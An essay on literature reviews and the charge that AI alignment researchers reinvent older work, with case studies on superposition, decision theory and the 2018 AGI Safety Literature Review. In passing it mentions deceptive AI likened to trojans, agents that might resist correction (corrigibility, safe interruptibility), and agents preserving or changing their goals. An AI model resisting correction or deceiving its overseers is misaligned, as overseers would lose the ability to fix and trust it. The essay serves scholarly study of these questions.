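# Literature reviews, surveys and newsletters as remedies for reinvention in AI alignment

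## The charge of reinvention and what a review could do about it

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that their makers or users intend. Some alignment researchers work at the companies that build the largest models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at nonprofit institutes, in university departments, or independently. The community began small. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated early on that the world had about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working to make machine learning more capable.

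Alignment researchers publish much of their work first on web forums, chiefly LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum (the discussion site of the effective altruism movement). Authors decide when to post, and readers then vote and comment on the piece. The votes count towards the author's "karma". Unlike a journal article, a post doesn't go to referees who could hold it back for leaving out earlier work. Authors can publish quickly to readers who already know the problem, but they may spend months on a question that an economist or neuroscientist settled decades ago, and their readers may not know about the earlier work either.

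The risk of reinvention is probably greatest in agent foundations, the theoretical branch of alignment that studies how idealized agents should make decisions, how they can be uncertain about mathematics and reason about themselves, and what it means for them to have goals. Philosophers, logicians and economists worked on most of these questions long before alignment researchers did.

Critics inside and outside the AI alignment community say that its researchers keep rediscovering what is already known in older fields. Literature reviews, yearly roundups, newsletters and surveys of research agendas look like the natural remedy, since the people who write them try to keep track of what others have written. How much they can help depends on what has gone wrong, and people use "reinvention" to mean several different things.

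### What counts as reinvention

In forum threads of 2023 and 2024, contributors tried to collect cases of reinvention and disagreed about some of them. One was "conservation of expected evidence", a LessWrong phrase for the rule that nobody can expect, on average, new evidence to shift their beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 30% chance of having a disease and expects a test to come back positive half of the time. If a positive result would raise the chance to 50%, a negative one must lower it to 10%, because the two must average to the original 30%. The rule is a case of the law of iterated expectations, E[E[X|Y]] = E[X], with X equal to 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. One contributor listed it as a reinvention and pointed out that the original post never mentioned the law. Another replied that the author had surely not worked out the theorem from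 scratch, and had at worst renamed it.

The reply is right to distinguish reinvention from relabelling. Reinvention is arriving at an idea again without knowing or using its antecedent, meaning an earlier work that states the same idea or result, or a closely related one. This wastes the researcher's time. Relabelling is giving a known idea a new name. It does the author no harm, but a reader who has met only the new name cannot look up what statisticians have written about the idea under its old name.

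Some people defend giving an old idea a new name. "Moloch" is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for situations in which everyone acts sensibly and everyone ends up worse off. Game theorists would call this a Nash equilibrium that is not Pareto efficient: no player gains by changing course alone, yet some other outcome would be better for at least one player and worse for none. One contributor conceded that the core idea is close to trivial but argued that the new name helps people see an old problem from another angle, which may be a better way to teach it. Someone else allowed that the concept would add something real if it had joined up previously separate fields. That would be an improvement on a known idea, which hardly anyone objects to. Reaching an old result by a second route can also be useful as independent confirmation. But nobody can tell an improvement or a confirmation from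 a repetition until somebody has found the earlier work and compared the two.

In agent foundations, one possible reinvention is updateless decision theory, on which an agent follows the policy it would have picked before it learned anything about its situation. A contributor traced the key idea to "resolute choice", an older proposal in philosophy that an agent should carry out a plan it has adopted, even at a point where it would do something else if it chose afresh. The same person traced a related forum theory, logical decision theory, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's variant of causal decision theory (on which agents should choose by the effects of their acts). But the contributor was unsure how either forum theory is formally specified, since people seem to switch between different senses of "updateless". Such shifts in meaning make it hard to match an idea to its antecedent.

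The accusation can misfire as well. One person suspected that "moral circle" was a new label for existing psychology, and learned that the philosopher Peter Singer had coined the term in 1981 and that moral philosophers had used it for a long time. Another had checked the claim that research on human extinction repeats what disaster planners and insurers already do, and reported that those fields had looked only at far smaller catastrophes. (A third thought this too strong.)

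### The superposition example

A more fully documented accusation concerns interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. In *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, Stephen Casper (2023) argued that safety researchers had reinvented, reframed or renamed several existing lines of work, including "superposition". Casper was then a PhD student at MIT who worked on interpretability himself (Filan, 2023).

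For each input, a layer of a network holds a list of *m* numbers, which can be treated as a point in *m*-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction in that space. At most *m* directions can all be at right angles to one another. Superposition is the idea that networks store more than *m* features by using directions that overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is present, others with overlapping directions look slightly present too.

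Two features in a single dimension show how this can work. Let x₁ and x₂ be their nonnegative strengths, and store only h = x₁ − x₂. To read them back, take h for the first and −h for the second, and replace any negative value with zero (an operation known as a ReLU). If only the first feature is present, at strength 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the two readings are 0.8 and 0, both correct. Errors occur only when both features are present. If each appears independently one time in a hundred, that happens one time in ten thousand. The ReLU is essential because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes, any purely linear readout leaves at least half of the variance of each feature unexplained.

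Casper named several antecedents. In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described codes in which a group of neurons represents more things than it has neurons. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Arora, Li and colleagues studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers, or vectors, that language software uses to represent words. They showed that the vector for "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses (the garment, the drawn match, the physical act), with weights that reflect how often each sense occurs. They called this "linear superposition" and recovered the senses by sparse coding, which rebuilds each word's vector from a few elements of a shared set of about 2,000.

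Casper's main comparison, though, was with "entanglement", the word Yoshua Bengio and colleagues used in 2012 for the way networks mix up separate factors, such as the lighting and the angle of a photograph. A large literature on disentangling such factors followed. In 2017 and 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues published papers on "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and the 2020 paper also used the word "superposition". Casper found that these papers hardly discussed the entanglement literature; the 2020 paper mentioned it once, without a citation. He thought that, as a result, two groups of researchers were working on the same problem under different names.

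He made an exception for the related-work discussion in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which he rightly called much more thorough. These researchers, most of them at Anthropic, wrote at the start that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea", and they credited Arora and colleagues with the earliest use of the term for artificial networks that they knew of. They added a demonstration, in which they trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions, for instance 20 features into 5, and then reconstruct them. Because they had made the features themselves, they could check exactly what a network had stored. Networks without a ReLU at the output kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, however rare the features were. Networks with an output ReLU did the same when features were common, but as features became rarer,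 they began to store extra ones, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions, like the x₁ − x₂ code above.

Elhage and colleagues also explain how their problem differs from related ones. Disentanglement researchers tend to assume a small number of important factors and try to give each its own axis, whereas superposition involves a great many rare features that each matter little. In compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a mostly-zero signal from a few measurements, the decoder can run any computation, while the toy network has only one matrix and a ReLU. Any limit on the stronger decoder also applies to the weaker one, so they could borrow the theorem that recovering n numbers, of which at most k are nonzero, takes on the order of k·log(n/k) measurements. If each feature is absent with probability S, about (1 − S)n are present at once, and the network needs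 at least on the order of n(1 − S)·log(1/(1 − S)) dimensions. For a given rarity, the number of features can therefore grow at most in proportion to the number of dimensions, though the limit is about five times higher when features are present 1% of the time rather than 10%. They did warn that the connection to compressed sensing is not entirely straightforward.

A few months after Casper's post, *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) revisited Thorpe's examples of how a brain could represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, it could use one neuron for each of the sixteen combinations, four neurons for colour and four for shape, or only four neurons in total, with a different on-off pattern for each combination. Neuroscientists had traditionally placed such codes on a single scale from "local" to "distributed". Olah argued that the eight-neuron and four-neuron codes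 follow two competing strategies, composition and superposition, and that the gains of one come at the expense of the other. He did not claim the point was new, and he asked readers to send him any earlier statement of it.

Nobody now seriously disputes that the general idea of superposition is old. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of one of Anthropic's language models, says that superposition is arguably just compressed sensing and a related piece of mathematics, taken seriously for neural networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes it as a founding observation of computational neuroscience, where it has a different name. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) traces the formal definition to Paul Smolensky in 1990.

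But these terms are not all equivalent. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating orthogonal features away from the neurons can produce polysemantic neurons without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* also defends this distinction. Shi and colleagues add that sparse coding has an additional requirement when applied to a trained network. It has to find the features that the network itself uses, and a set of elements that reconstructs the data well may not be those features.

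Casper's charge is fair to the 2017 and 2020 papers insofar as they relabelled older ideas and cited earlier work thinly. He thought that their authors knew the entanglement literature, which rules out reinvention in the strict sense. The charge mostly fails against the 2022 paper. Researchers also went on to use the older mathematics. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, trained a sparse autoencoder (a small network that does sparse coding) on artificial data and recovered almost exactly the features they had put in. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) treats the path from the superposition hypothesis to sparse autoencoders as the model of how a theoretical idea can change practice. In 2025, Casper joined researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind as a co-author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*,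 by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues.

Some of Casper's other pairings were looser, as commenters pointed out. One thought it a stretch to treat deceptive AI as nearly the same problem as "trojans", the hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. Another compared finite factored sets, an agent-foundations framework for working out what causes what when the variables aren't fixed in advance, with causal representation learning, a busy academic field. Asked where academics had anticipated the framework, this commenter answered that they had not. The commenter said the two were different theories about the same question, but that someone who hasn't read the work of hundreds of others on that question is unlikely to improve on it. That may well be true, but working on the same question is much weaker evidence of reinvention than reaching the same result.

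### Why researchers do not "stack"

A 2023 post raised a related problem, which it called "stacking". Researchers stack if quadrupling a skilled team lets it finish in about a quarter of the time. The author thought that alignment researchers do not stack, because each gifted newcomer sets off in a new direction. On this view, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's best-known theorists, do not speed up each other's work, and the next newcomer speeds up neither. The author had tried several ways of getting people to stack and had failed. The author's explanation was that the space of possible approaches is enormous, few people have an intuition to guide them through it, and two such people seldom share the same one. Pursuing many separate approaches might even be healthy, but it does not save time, because if every approach takes thirty years, a hundred pursued at once also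 take thirty years.

Commenters disputed the arithmetic. If each project instead has the same small chance of success every year, with an average wait of thirty years, then *n* separate projects have about *n* times the chance in any given year. The average wait for the first success is then 30/*n* years, the same as if everyone had worked together with perfect efficiency, so working separately loses no time. Which model fits better depends on whether alignment is more like a task that needs a fixed amount of accumulated work or a series of independent chances at success, and participants in the discussion offered impressions but no data.

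One commenter accepted the domain as the main cause and added another, the culture of the forums. The commenter thought the field's understanding of agents and predictive systems might be several years further on if people had built on the work of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist who treats the brain as a prediction machine. Instead, people preferred to formalize their own versions, which is more fun and earns more karma. In academia, even researchers who would rather not build on earlier work have to, because they otherwise have trouble getting published. Casper similarly reported that he had often heard people in safety interpretability advise their juniors to spend less time on the literature and dive into projects.

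A critic of Casper's post argued that separate groups use separate vocabularies in every science, that the literatures are too big and messy for anyone to engage with all of them, and that two papers on one topic rarely do the same technical thing. The complaint would be stronger if Casper could show that someone had claimed as new what a particular earlier paper had already done.

Failing to stack, or build on earlier work, is not quite the same as reinventing it. A researcher can open a new direction while citing all the relevant earlier work, and a closely coordinated team can still reinvent something. The proposed causes still matter to anyone thinking of writing a review. If the cause is the domain itself, there may be little to build on, and a reviewer can only report that. If the older literatures are too large to read, a reviewer who has read them can give people the help they need.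 If the cause is karma, a review makes earlier work easier to find but doesn't change the reward for ignoring it.

### Coverage, mapping and uptake

A reviewer can do two jobs, indexing and connecting. Indexing means listing, sorting and summarizing works so that people can find them. Connecting means identifying the earlier work that a forum idea corresponds to, and explaining where the two differ and what follows. Both are worth doing, but connecting answers the charge of reinvention. Three tests help show how far a review has got.

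A review's coverage, meaning which works it includes, depends partly on its search terms, because searching with new vocabulary tends to find new literature. Careful reviewers report how they searched, as Shi and colleagues do. They list nine search terms, including "superposition", "polysemanticity" and "dictionary learning", and they followed citations forwards and backwards from the works they found. But "disentanglement" is neither on the list nor among the neighbouring concepts they compare with superposition, even though this was the connection Casper had most wanted people to make more than three years earlier.

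A review can be judged on mapping, meaning whether it connects ideas to their antecedents. A comment by Fred Zhang, a PhD student at Berkeley, which Elhage and colleagues published alongside their paper, sets a good standard because it identifies an antecedent, how it differs from the new idea, and what follows from the connection. Elhage and colleagues had assigned each feature a "dimensionality", roughly the share of a dimension that it has to itself, and had noticed that these shares seem to add up to the number of dimensions when the features are efficiently packed. Zhang connected this measure to the leverage score, a familiar quantity in numerical linear algebra. Write Wᵢ for the vector that stores feature *i*. Both measures start from the same fraction, (Wᵢ·x)² / Σⱼ(Wⱼ·x)², which is feature *i*'s part of everything stored along a direction *x* of length one. The dimensionality uses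 the feature's own direction for *x*, while the leverage score uses whichever *x* makes the fraction largest. So a feature's dimensionality can never exceed its leverage score, and since leverage scores never add up to more than the number of dimensions, dimensionalities can't either. The post "Alignment Gaps" later set forum topics beside academic ones, but mappings as exact as Zhang's are rare.

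Uptake asks whether researchers then used the antecedents. They might borrow a theorem, or drop a question that turns out to have an answer, or at least cite the older work, which is the part that citation studies can count. The review also has to have had something to do with it. Sparse coding reached safety interpretability largely through a research paper and its follow-ups, so its success there is no credit to any survey. Casper, for his part, had co-written a survey of interpretability in 2022 that dealt with disentanglement, and in early 2023 he was still directing people to page 7 of it. (A few months is a short time in which to judge.)

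A survey can do well on one test and badly on another, as an invented example shows. A forum author publishes "Promise-locked agents", which argues that an AI should keep to its original plan even if it would later rather do something else. A reviewer includes the post in a survey of 200 works from that year, files it under decision theory, and summarizes it accurately in two sentences. The same survey has an entry for a book on resolute choice forty pages later, under economics. Anyone who looks for either work will find it, so the survey does well on coverage.

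However, the reviewer never mentions that the post and the book defend the same idea, or that the book's critics asked long ago why an agent's later self should feel bound by the earlier self's plan, a question the post doesn't consider. This omission is a failure of mapping. The following year, four authors who found "Promise-locked agents" through the survey write sequels to it. None of them opens the book, and one spends a summer on the critics' question without learning that anyone had asked it before, so there is no uptake either. Meanwhile, the reviewer has many readers and grateful comments, and the new name is better known.

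## The 2018 AGI Safety Literature Review

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system at least as capable as people across a broad range of mental work. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveyed writing on the risks of such a system and ways to prevent them. All three authors worked at the Australian National University. Marcus Hutter was best known for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, and Tom Everitt had been applying that model to safety questions.

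They published the review in two forms. The conference version fills nine pages in the 2018 proceedings of IJCAI, one of the main academic conferences on AI, which has a track for surveys. The longer version, posted on the preprint server arXiv that May, has about twenty pages of text and thirteen of references.

"AGI Safety Literature Review" was meant to be an accessible, up-to-date collection of references for two audiences: new researchers who want to enter AGI safety, and traditional AI researchers who want an overview of the problems and design ideas that the safety community had considered. Serving the second audience means bringing the safety community's ideas to academics, which is the reverse of what critics of reinvention ask for.

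### Scope and arrangement

Everitt and colleagues begin with ways to think about AGI before anyone knows how to build it. They start from Shane Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent π scores Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates μ. Simple environments therefore count for more. AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. The review then gathers predictions of when AGI will arrive (surveys of AI researchers had produced medians between 2040 and 2061), followed by safety problems, proposed solutions and a section on public policy.

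Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had surveyed the same field in 2014, in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*. They sorted proposals into social measures such as regulation, external constraints on the AI such as confinement, and safeguards built into its design. Among the designs, they separated top-down from bottom-up approaches, a division familiar from machine ethics. The 2018 review sorts by technical problem instead, which is less handy for deciding what a government should do about AGI but probably better for choosing a research topic. Everitt and colleagues call the 2014 survey extensive and refer readers to it for more on policy. They justify a new survey by how much the field had grown since, and they thank Sotala for his comments.

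The 2018 review mostly connects research agendas. By then several groups had published lists of the problems they considered important, each in its own vocabulary. Everitt and colleagues drew a diagram of nine boxes containing 48 problem names in total, with lines joining related problems. Two boxes belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that did much of the early work in agent foundations. Four more hold agendas from DeepMind, OpenAI and its collaborators, a group of computer scientists at UC Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The last three are for university centres at Oxford, Berkeley and the reviewers' own institution, whose agendas the reviewers inferred from recent publications.

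The text around the diagram explains some of the connections. One problem is whether an agent will cooperate when people try to fix a mistake in its design. This appears as "error-tolerant design" in MIRI's main agenda and as "corrigibility" in a 2015 paper, and DeepMind's list includes the related problem of "safe interruptibility". Another problem is how to build an agent that keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it, which MIRI lists under "highly reliable agent design" and DeepMind under "self-modification".

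This helped with relabelling, because a newcomer who had met only one name for a problem could now find papers under the others. But the agendas all date from 2014 to 2017, and nearly all come from groups that already knew of one another. The diagram doesn't show whether engineers or economists had an older name for any of the 48 problems. A line between two boxes also can't show how two problems differ, and the text discusses the differences only briefly.

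### What the bibliography contains

The longer version's reference list gives a fair picture of what the review covers. The counts below include each entry once, under the year printed in the list. "Community pages" are web pages outside LessWrong by people in or close to the alignment community: personal sites and blogs, MIRI's blog, and Arbital, a wiki that hosted much of Yudkowsky's writing on alignment. Pages by companies and university institutes don't count. AI Impacts, which collects data on AI progress, and 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, are close to the community and have their own row because a broader definition could reasonably include them. Some categories overlap.

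| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| All entries | 210 |
| LessWrong posts | 2 |
| Other community pages | 10 |
| Pages by AI Impacts and 80,000 Hours | 3 |
| Works from before 2000 | 14 |
| Works from 2014 or later | 160 |
| Works by at least one of the review's authors | 14 |

The 210 entries include the review itself, which is one of the 14 by its authors. Without it, they wrote 13 of the 209, which is not an excessive share for a group that had published so much on the subject.

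Everitt and colleagues cite little forum work. The two LessWrong posts they cite are both by Yudkowsky, from 2008 and 2009. The other community pages include three posts by Christiano, two essays by the writer Gwern Branwen and two more pages by Yudkowsky. The Alignment Forum opened to the public only after the review came out, but MIRI had run a similar site, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, since 2015, and the review cites nothing from it. Everitt and colleagues relied mostly on the community's conference papers and technical reports. That may have been sensible for an academic audience, but it left out most of what the community had written.

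Only a few of the 14 works from before 2000 connect the review to older scholarship. Four are by Hubert Dreyfus, J. R. Lucas, Roger Penrose and John Searle, sceptics about machine intelligence whom the review cites together in one sentence for objections that David Chalmers had answered. Three concern an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself faster and faster. Three more are Ray Solomonoff's papers on inductive inference, and one is the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (training by reward).

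Everitt and colleagues use the remaining three citations to connect ideas from AI safety with ideas outside it. They compare Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, to David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. They cite Charles Goodhart for an economic law about performance measures. They cite Daniel Dennett on aggressive memes when discussing Christiano's argument that a certain idealized way of forming beliefs is open to manipulation. Christiano argues that some hypotheses about the world contain simulated agents, who have a reason to influence anyone who relies on those hypotheses. The likeness is loose, and Everitt and colleagues say only that the problem "bears some semblance" to aggressive memes.

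In the conference version, Everitt and colleagues list only 33 references and refer readers to the longer version for the rest. Six of the 33 are their own work, none dates from before 2005, and none is a blog or forum post. The text still mentions Hume, Goodhart and posts by Christiano, but a reader with only the proceedings would have trouble finding the sources.

### Decision theory

Decision theory is the study of which option an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In the longer version, Everitt and colleagues give it one paragraph. They name causal and evidential decision theory as the most established theories for agents that are part of the world they act on. Their only citation for either is a 2015 paper by Everitt, Jan Leike and Hutter, which formalizes both for sequences of choices. They then recommend functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares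 set out in 2017, and write that it "appears to avoid all known weaknesses" of the other two.

Philosophers usually introduce these theories with Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor who is right 99% of the time offers you two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. An evidential decision theorist treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. They therefore take only the opaque box.

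A causal decision theorist points out that the money is already in place. If *p* is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking it alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is. So the causal theorist takes both boxes, and usually ends up with less money than someone who takes only the opaque box.

Evidential decision theory has its own difficulty. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a liking for cigarettes and cancer. An evidential theorist seems bound to refuse a cigarette, because smoking would be bad news about the gene, even though refusing would not remove it. Under functional decision theory, an agent should ask what would happen if its decision procedure gave each possible answer wherever it runs. The agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has in effect run the procedure, but it smokes in the cigarette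 case because the gene has not.

This sounds like the best of both only if taking both boxes is a mistake, which many philosophers deny. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978, and David Lewis in 1981, that a predictor who rewards irrationality doesn't make it rational. When David Bourget and Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009, 31% favoured two boxes, 21% favoured one, and the rest gave some other answer. Listing two-boxing as a known weakness takes a side in a dispute that was already forty years old, and a newcomer wouldn't learn from the paragraph that the dispute exists.

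Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, had refereed the functional decision theory paper for a philosophy journal. He later explained in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he had recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round and the editors rejected it. He thought the paper made a significant point, but he complained, among other things, that Yudkowsky and Soares had not placed their theory correctly in the existing literature.

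Schwarz also thinks functional decision theory is wrong. In one of his counterexamples, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make him miserable, and that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. So under functional decision theory, he should have children, even though he already exists and nothing he does now can change what his father did. Schwarz considers this plainly bad advice.

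Defenders on LessWrong replied that people who follow the theory do better in such cases, since those who don't follow it were never born. Schwarz answered that he was a two-boxer anyway. He added that if he wanted to build an agent that would do well for itself, he would make it care about other people and its own integrity rather than give it a new decision theory. The LessWrong user who shared Schwarz's post, *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, attributed his objections to confusion about the theory and declined to reply on his blog.

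In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill observed that many people in the rationality community around LessWrong take the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not. In his best-known counterexample, you must take one of two boxes. The right box is safe but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left box if and only if she expected you to take the right one. She has left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box, so you know the bomb is in the left. According to functional decision theory, you should still take the left box and burn to death, because people whose decision procedure picks the left box save $100 and almost never find a bomb.

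Everitt and colleagues could not have cited either critique, since both came out after the review. They could have cited the older defences of two-boxing, which had been in print for decades, but didn't. Neither critique strictly refutes their sentence, which says only that functional decision theory avoids the weaknesses of its two rivals; the theory might still have new ones. They also write that functional decision theory consolidates years of research, but don't cite the LessWrong posts where much of that research took place.

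The bibliography does include one philosopher of rational choice, Brian Hedden. He argued in a 2015 book that what it is rational to do now depends only on your present state of mind, so earlier plans have no special authority. This is close to the opposite of resolute choice, the proposed antecedent of updateless decision theory. Everitt and colleagues cite the book under the heading "Weakening the agent concept" for its discussion of personal identity, and don't connect it with decision theory.

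### Programs that read each other's code

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish players both defect and get 1 point each.

Cooperation can be an equilibrium if each player must instead submit a program that can read the other program's source code before it moves. One such program cooperates if the other code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program will meet defection and get at most 1, so neither gains by switching. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described programs of this kind in the 1980s. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz named the idea "program equilibrium"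 and proved more generally that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee alone.

A single stray comment in the code makes these programs defect. In 2014 Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues, several of them at MIRI, proposed a program that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs will cooperate, rather than wait for each other forever, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. The theorem is that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P has a proof, each program will find that its opponent cooperates and so cooperate itself, which makes P true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves P. Each program finds the proof, and both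 cooperate, even if they were written in different styles.

LaVictoire and colleagues built on Tennenholtz's idea of program equilibrium rather than reinventing it. They put his term in their title, explained that earlier constructions needed nearly identical programs, and offered theirs as an improvement. Everitt and colleagues cite the paper without mentioning Tennenholtz or source code. They cite it in arguing that most agents have a reason to preserve their goals, but that there are exceptions when other agents respond to those goals. For instance, an agent might want to change itself so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it.

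The missing antecedent for that example is the philosopher David Gauthier, not Tennenholtz. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that a self-interested person has reason to become someone who keeps agreements, because other people can partly see what sort of person they are dealing with. Critics then debated for years whether it is still rational to keep an agreement once the other side has done its part. Their conclusions would be relevant to anyone designing an agent that changes its goals to win trust.

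The omission of Tennenholtz does less harm, because a curious reader would find his work by following the citation. It's still a small failure to map the literature, because the sentence doesn't indicate that game theorists had spent decades on programs that inspect each other, so readers have little reason to follow the citation.

### Logical uncertainty

Standard probability theory requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows. For example, the definition of π implies that its 50th decimal digit is 0, so an agent that knows the definition must give that statement a probability of 1, even if it has never done the calculation. A person who hasn't done the calculation would say about one in ten. Logical uncertainty is the study of how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't yet proved or refuted.

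Here Everitt and colleagues do cite earlier academic work, crediting the philosopher and logician Haim Gaifman (2004) with observing that probability theory assumes this kind of omniscience. They then go straight to logical induction, the "impressive" recent theory of Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI. The theory treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. An agent reasons well, in this theory, if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profit from its prices while risking only a limited loss. If the agent kept pricing provable statements too low, a trader who noticed could keep buying them at a profit, so the agent has to learn such patterns eventually.

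Of the four topics, this one is mapped best, but the mapping is still incomplete. Everitt and colleagues cite Gaifman for stating the problem, though he also proposed a way to solve it in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*. They don't say how his approach compares with Garrabrant's or what the newer theory adds. Nor do they mention Ian Hacking, who in 1967 proposed a more realistic theory of probability for people who are not logically omniscient. The statistician I. J. Good had written about probabilities that change through thought alone, without new evidence, but they cite his 1966 paper on "ultraintelligent" machines only for the intelligence explosion.

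Gaifman's paper is harder to find from the conference version, where Everitt and colleagues misdate it to 2014 and omit it from the printed references.

### Connections to economics

The review's short paragraph "Connections to economics" contains two of its clearest mappings. Everitt and colleagues write that the problem of giving an AI the right goals may be an instance of Goodhart's law, roughly the idea that a measure of performance stops being a good one once people optimize for it. They add that it may also be a principal-agent problem, the economist's term for the problem of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests. For each comparison, they cite a paper from earlier in 2018 that develops it. Shah (2018) had summarized one of these papers, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, in *The Alignment Newsletter #3* only a month before the review.

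In four sentences, the paragraph includes earlier related work and a pointer to further reading. It leaves out what follows from either connection, such as which remedies for principal-agent problems would still work if the agent were a machine. Still, the decision theory paragraph is at least as long and has no such pointer.

The review looks back elsewhere too, but usually only within the field. Everitt and colleagues trace the argument that an agent should not want to change its own goals, because its future self would then do worse by its present ones, "back to at least" 2007 and 2008, when Jürgen Schmidhuber and Steve Omohundro gave versions of it. From a formal treatment by Everitt and others, they report three conditions that the argument needs: the agent judges the future by its current goals, it foresees how changing itself would affect its behaviour, and the goals themselves don't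 favour the change. This is an advance on the informal argument. But the economist Robert Strotz had asked in 1955 what people should do if they foresee that their future selves will disagree with them, and discussed how they might bind those selves in advance. His problem isn't identical, but a sentence comparing the two would have been worthwhile.

In their paragraph on interpretability, Everitt and colleagues praise a "beautiful" 2017 article by Olah and colleagues on visualizing what image networks detect. They don't mention disentanglement, the neighbouring literature that Casper complained five years later was being neglected. For safe exploration, which means learning without making disastrous mistakes, they do refer readers to an existing academic survey of safe reinforcement learning.

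### What readers made of it

A reader who found the review through LessWrong asked how it improved on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 list of research problems. The reader also asked which problem would make the best thesis topic, and whether anyone had graphed which problems had to be solved before others. These are questions a prospective newcomer would ask, and the review was written for newcomers. It collected the problems but did not rank them or show which depended on others.

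A couple of years later, a commenter on the EA Forum called it the only literature review of the field they had seen. They thought it was OK and covered a lot of ground, but it was getting old and they weren't satisfied with how it organized the work. Scattered remarks from two readers can't represent everyone's views, but they do suggest that people wanted the review to map current research and judged it on that basis. Neither reader asked how it treated older scholarship.

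By 2022, at least some overviews of the field no longer pointed readers to the 2018 review. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, by Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, listed six earlier overviews, including a yearly literature review, a list of organisations and several forum posts, but not the 2018 review. Larsen and Lifland didn't claim that the list was complete, and a collection of references that had been "up-to-date" in May 2018 was bound to lose its main attraction within a few years.

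The review doesn't mention Nozick, Lewis, Gauthier or Tennenholtz, so it couldn't have pointed readers directly to their work, though a reader could have reached Tennenholtz through the paper by LaVictoire and colleagues. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld, who has worked on cooperation between AI systems, published a more robust version of program equilibrium that starts from Tennenholtz, but he didn't get that reference from the review. The review does cite Gaifman, but Garrabrant and colleagues had already discussed his work in their own paper, where a reader studying logical induction would have found it. The review is most likely to have made a difference with Goodhart's law and the principal-agent problem, although other authors had just connected these to AI alignment in their own papers.

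### Was it meant to do this?

Everitt and colleagues promised an accessible set of references for newcomers, not a history of ideas, so it is unfair to fault their nine-page survey for leaving out Nozick. A doctoral student choosing a topic needs to know what people are working on this year. The proceedings had room for less than a sixth of the references, and adding any older paper would have meant dropping a newer one. The survey also introduced blog posts by Christiano and Yudkowsky to academics who would probably never have looked for them.

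The defence works well for the nine-page version, which, to save space, omits the paragraphs on decision theory, morality, using the human brain as a model for AI, and confining an AI. The complaint about philosophers therefore applies only to the longer version, which has room for thirteen pages of references and a mention of a computer game about paperclips.

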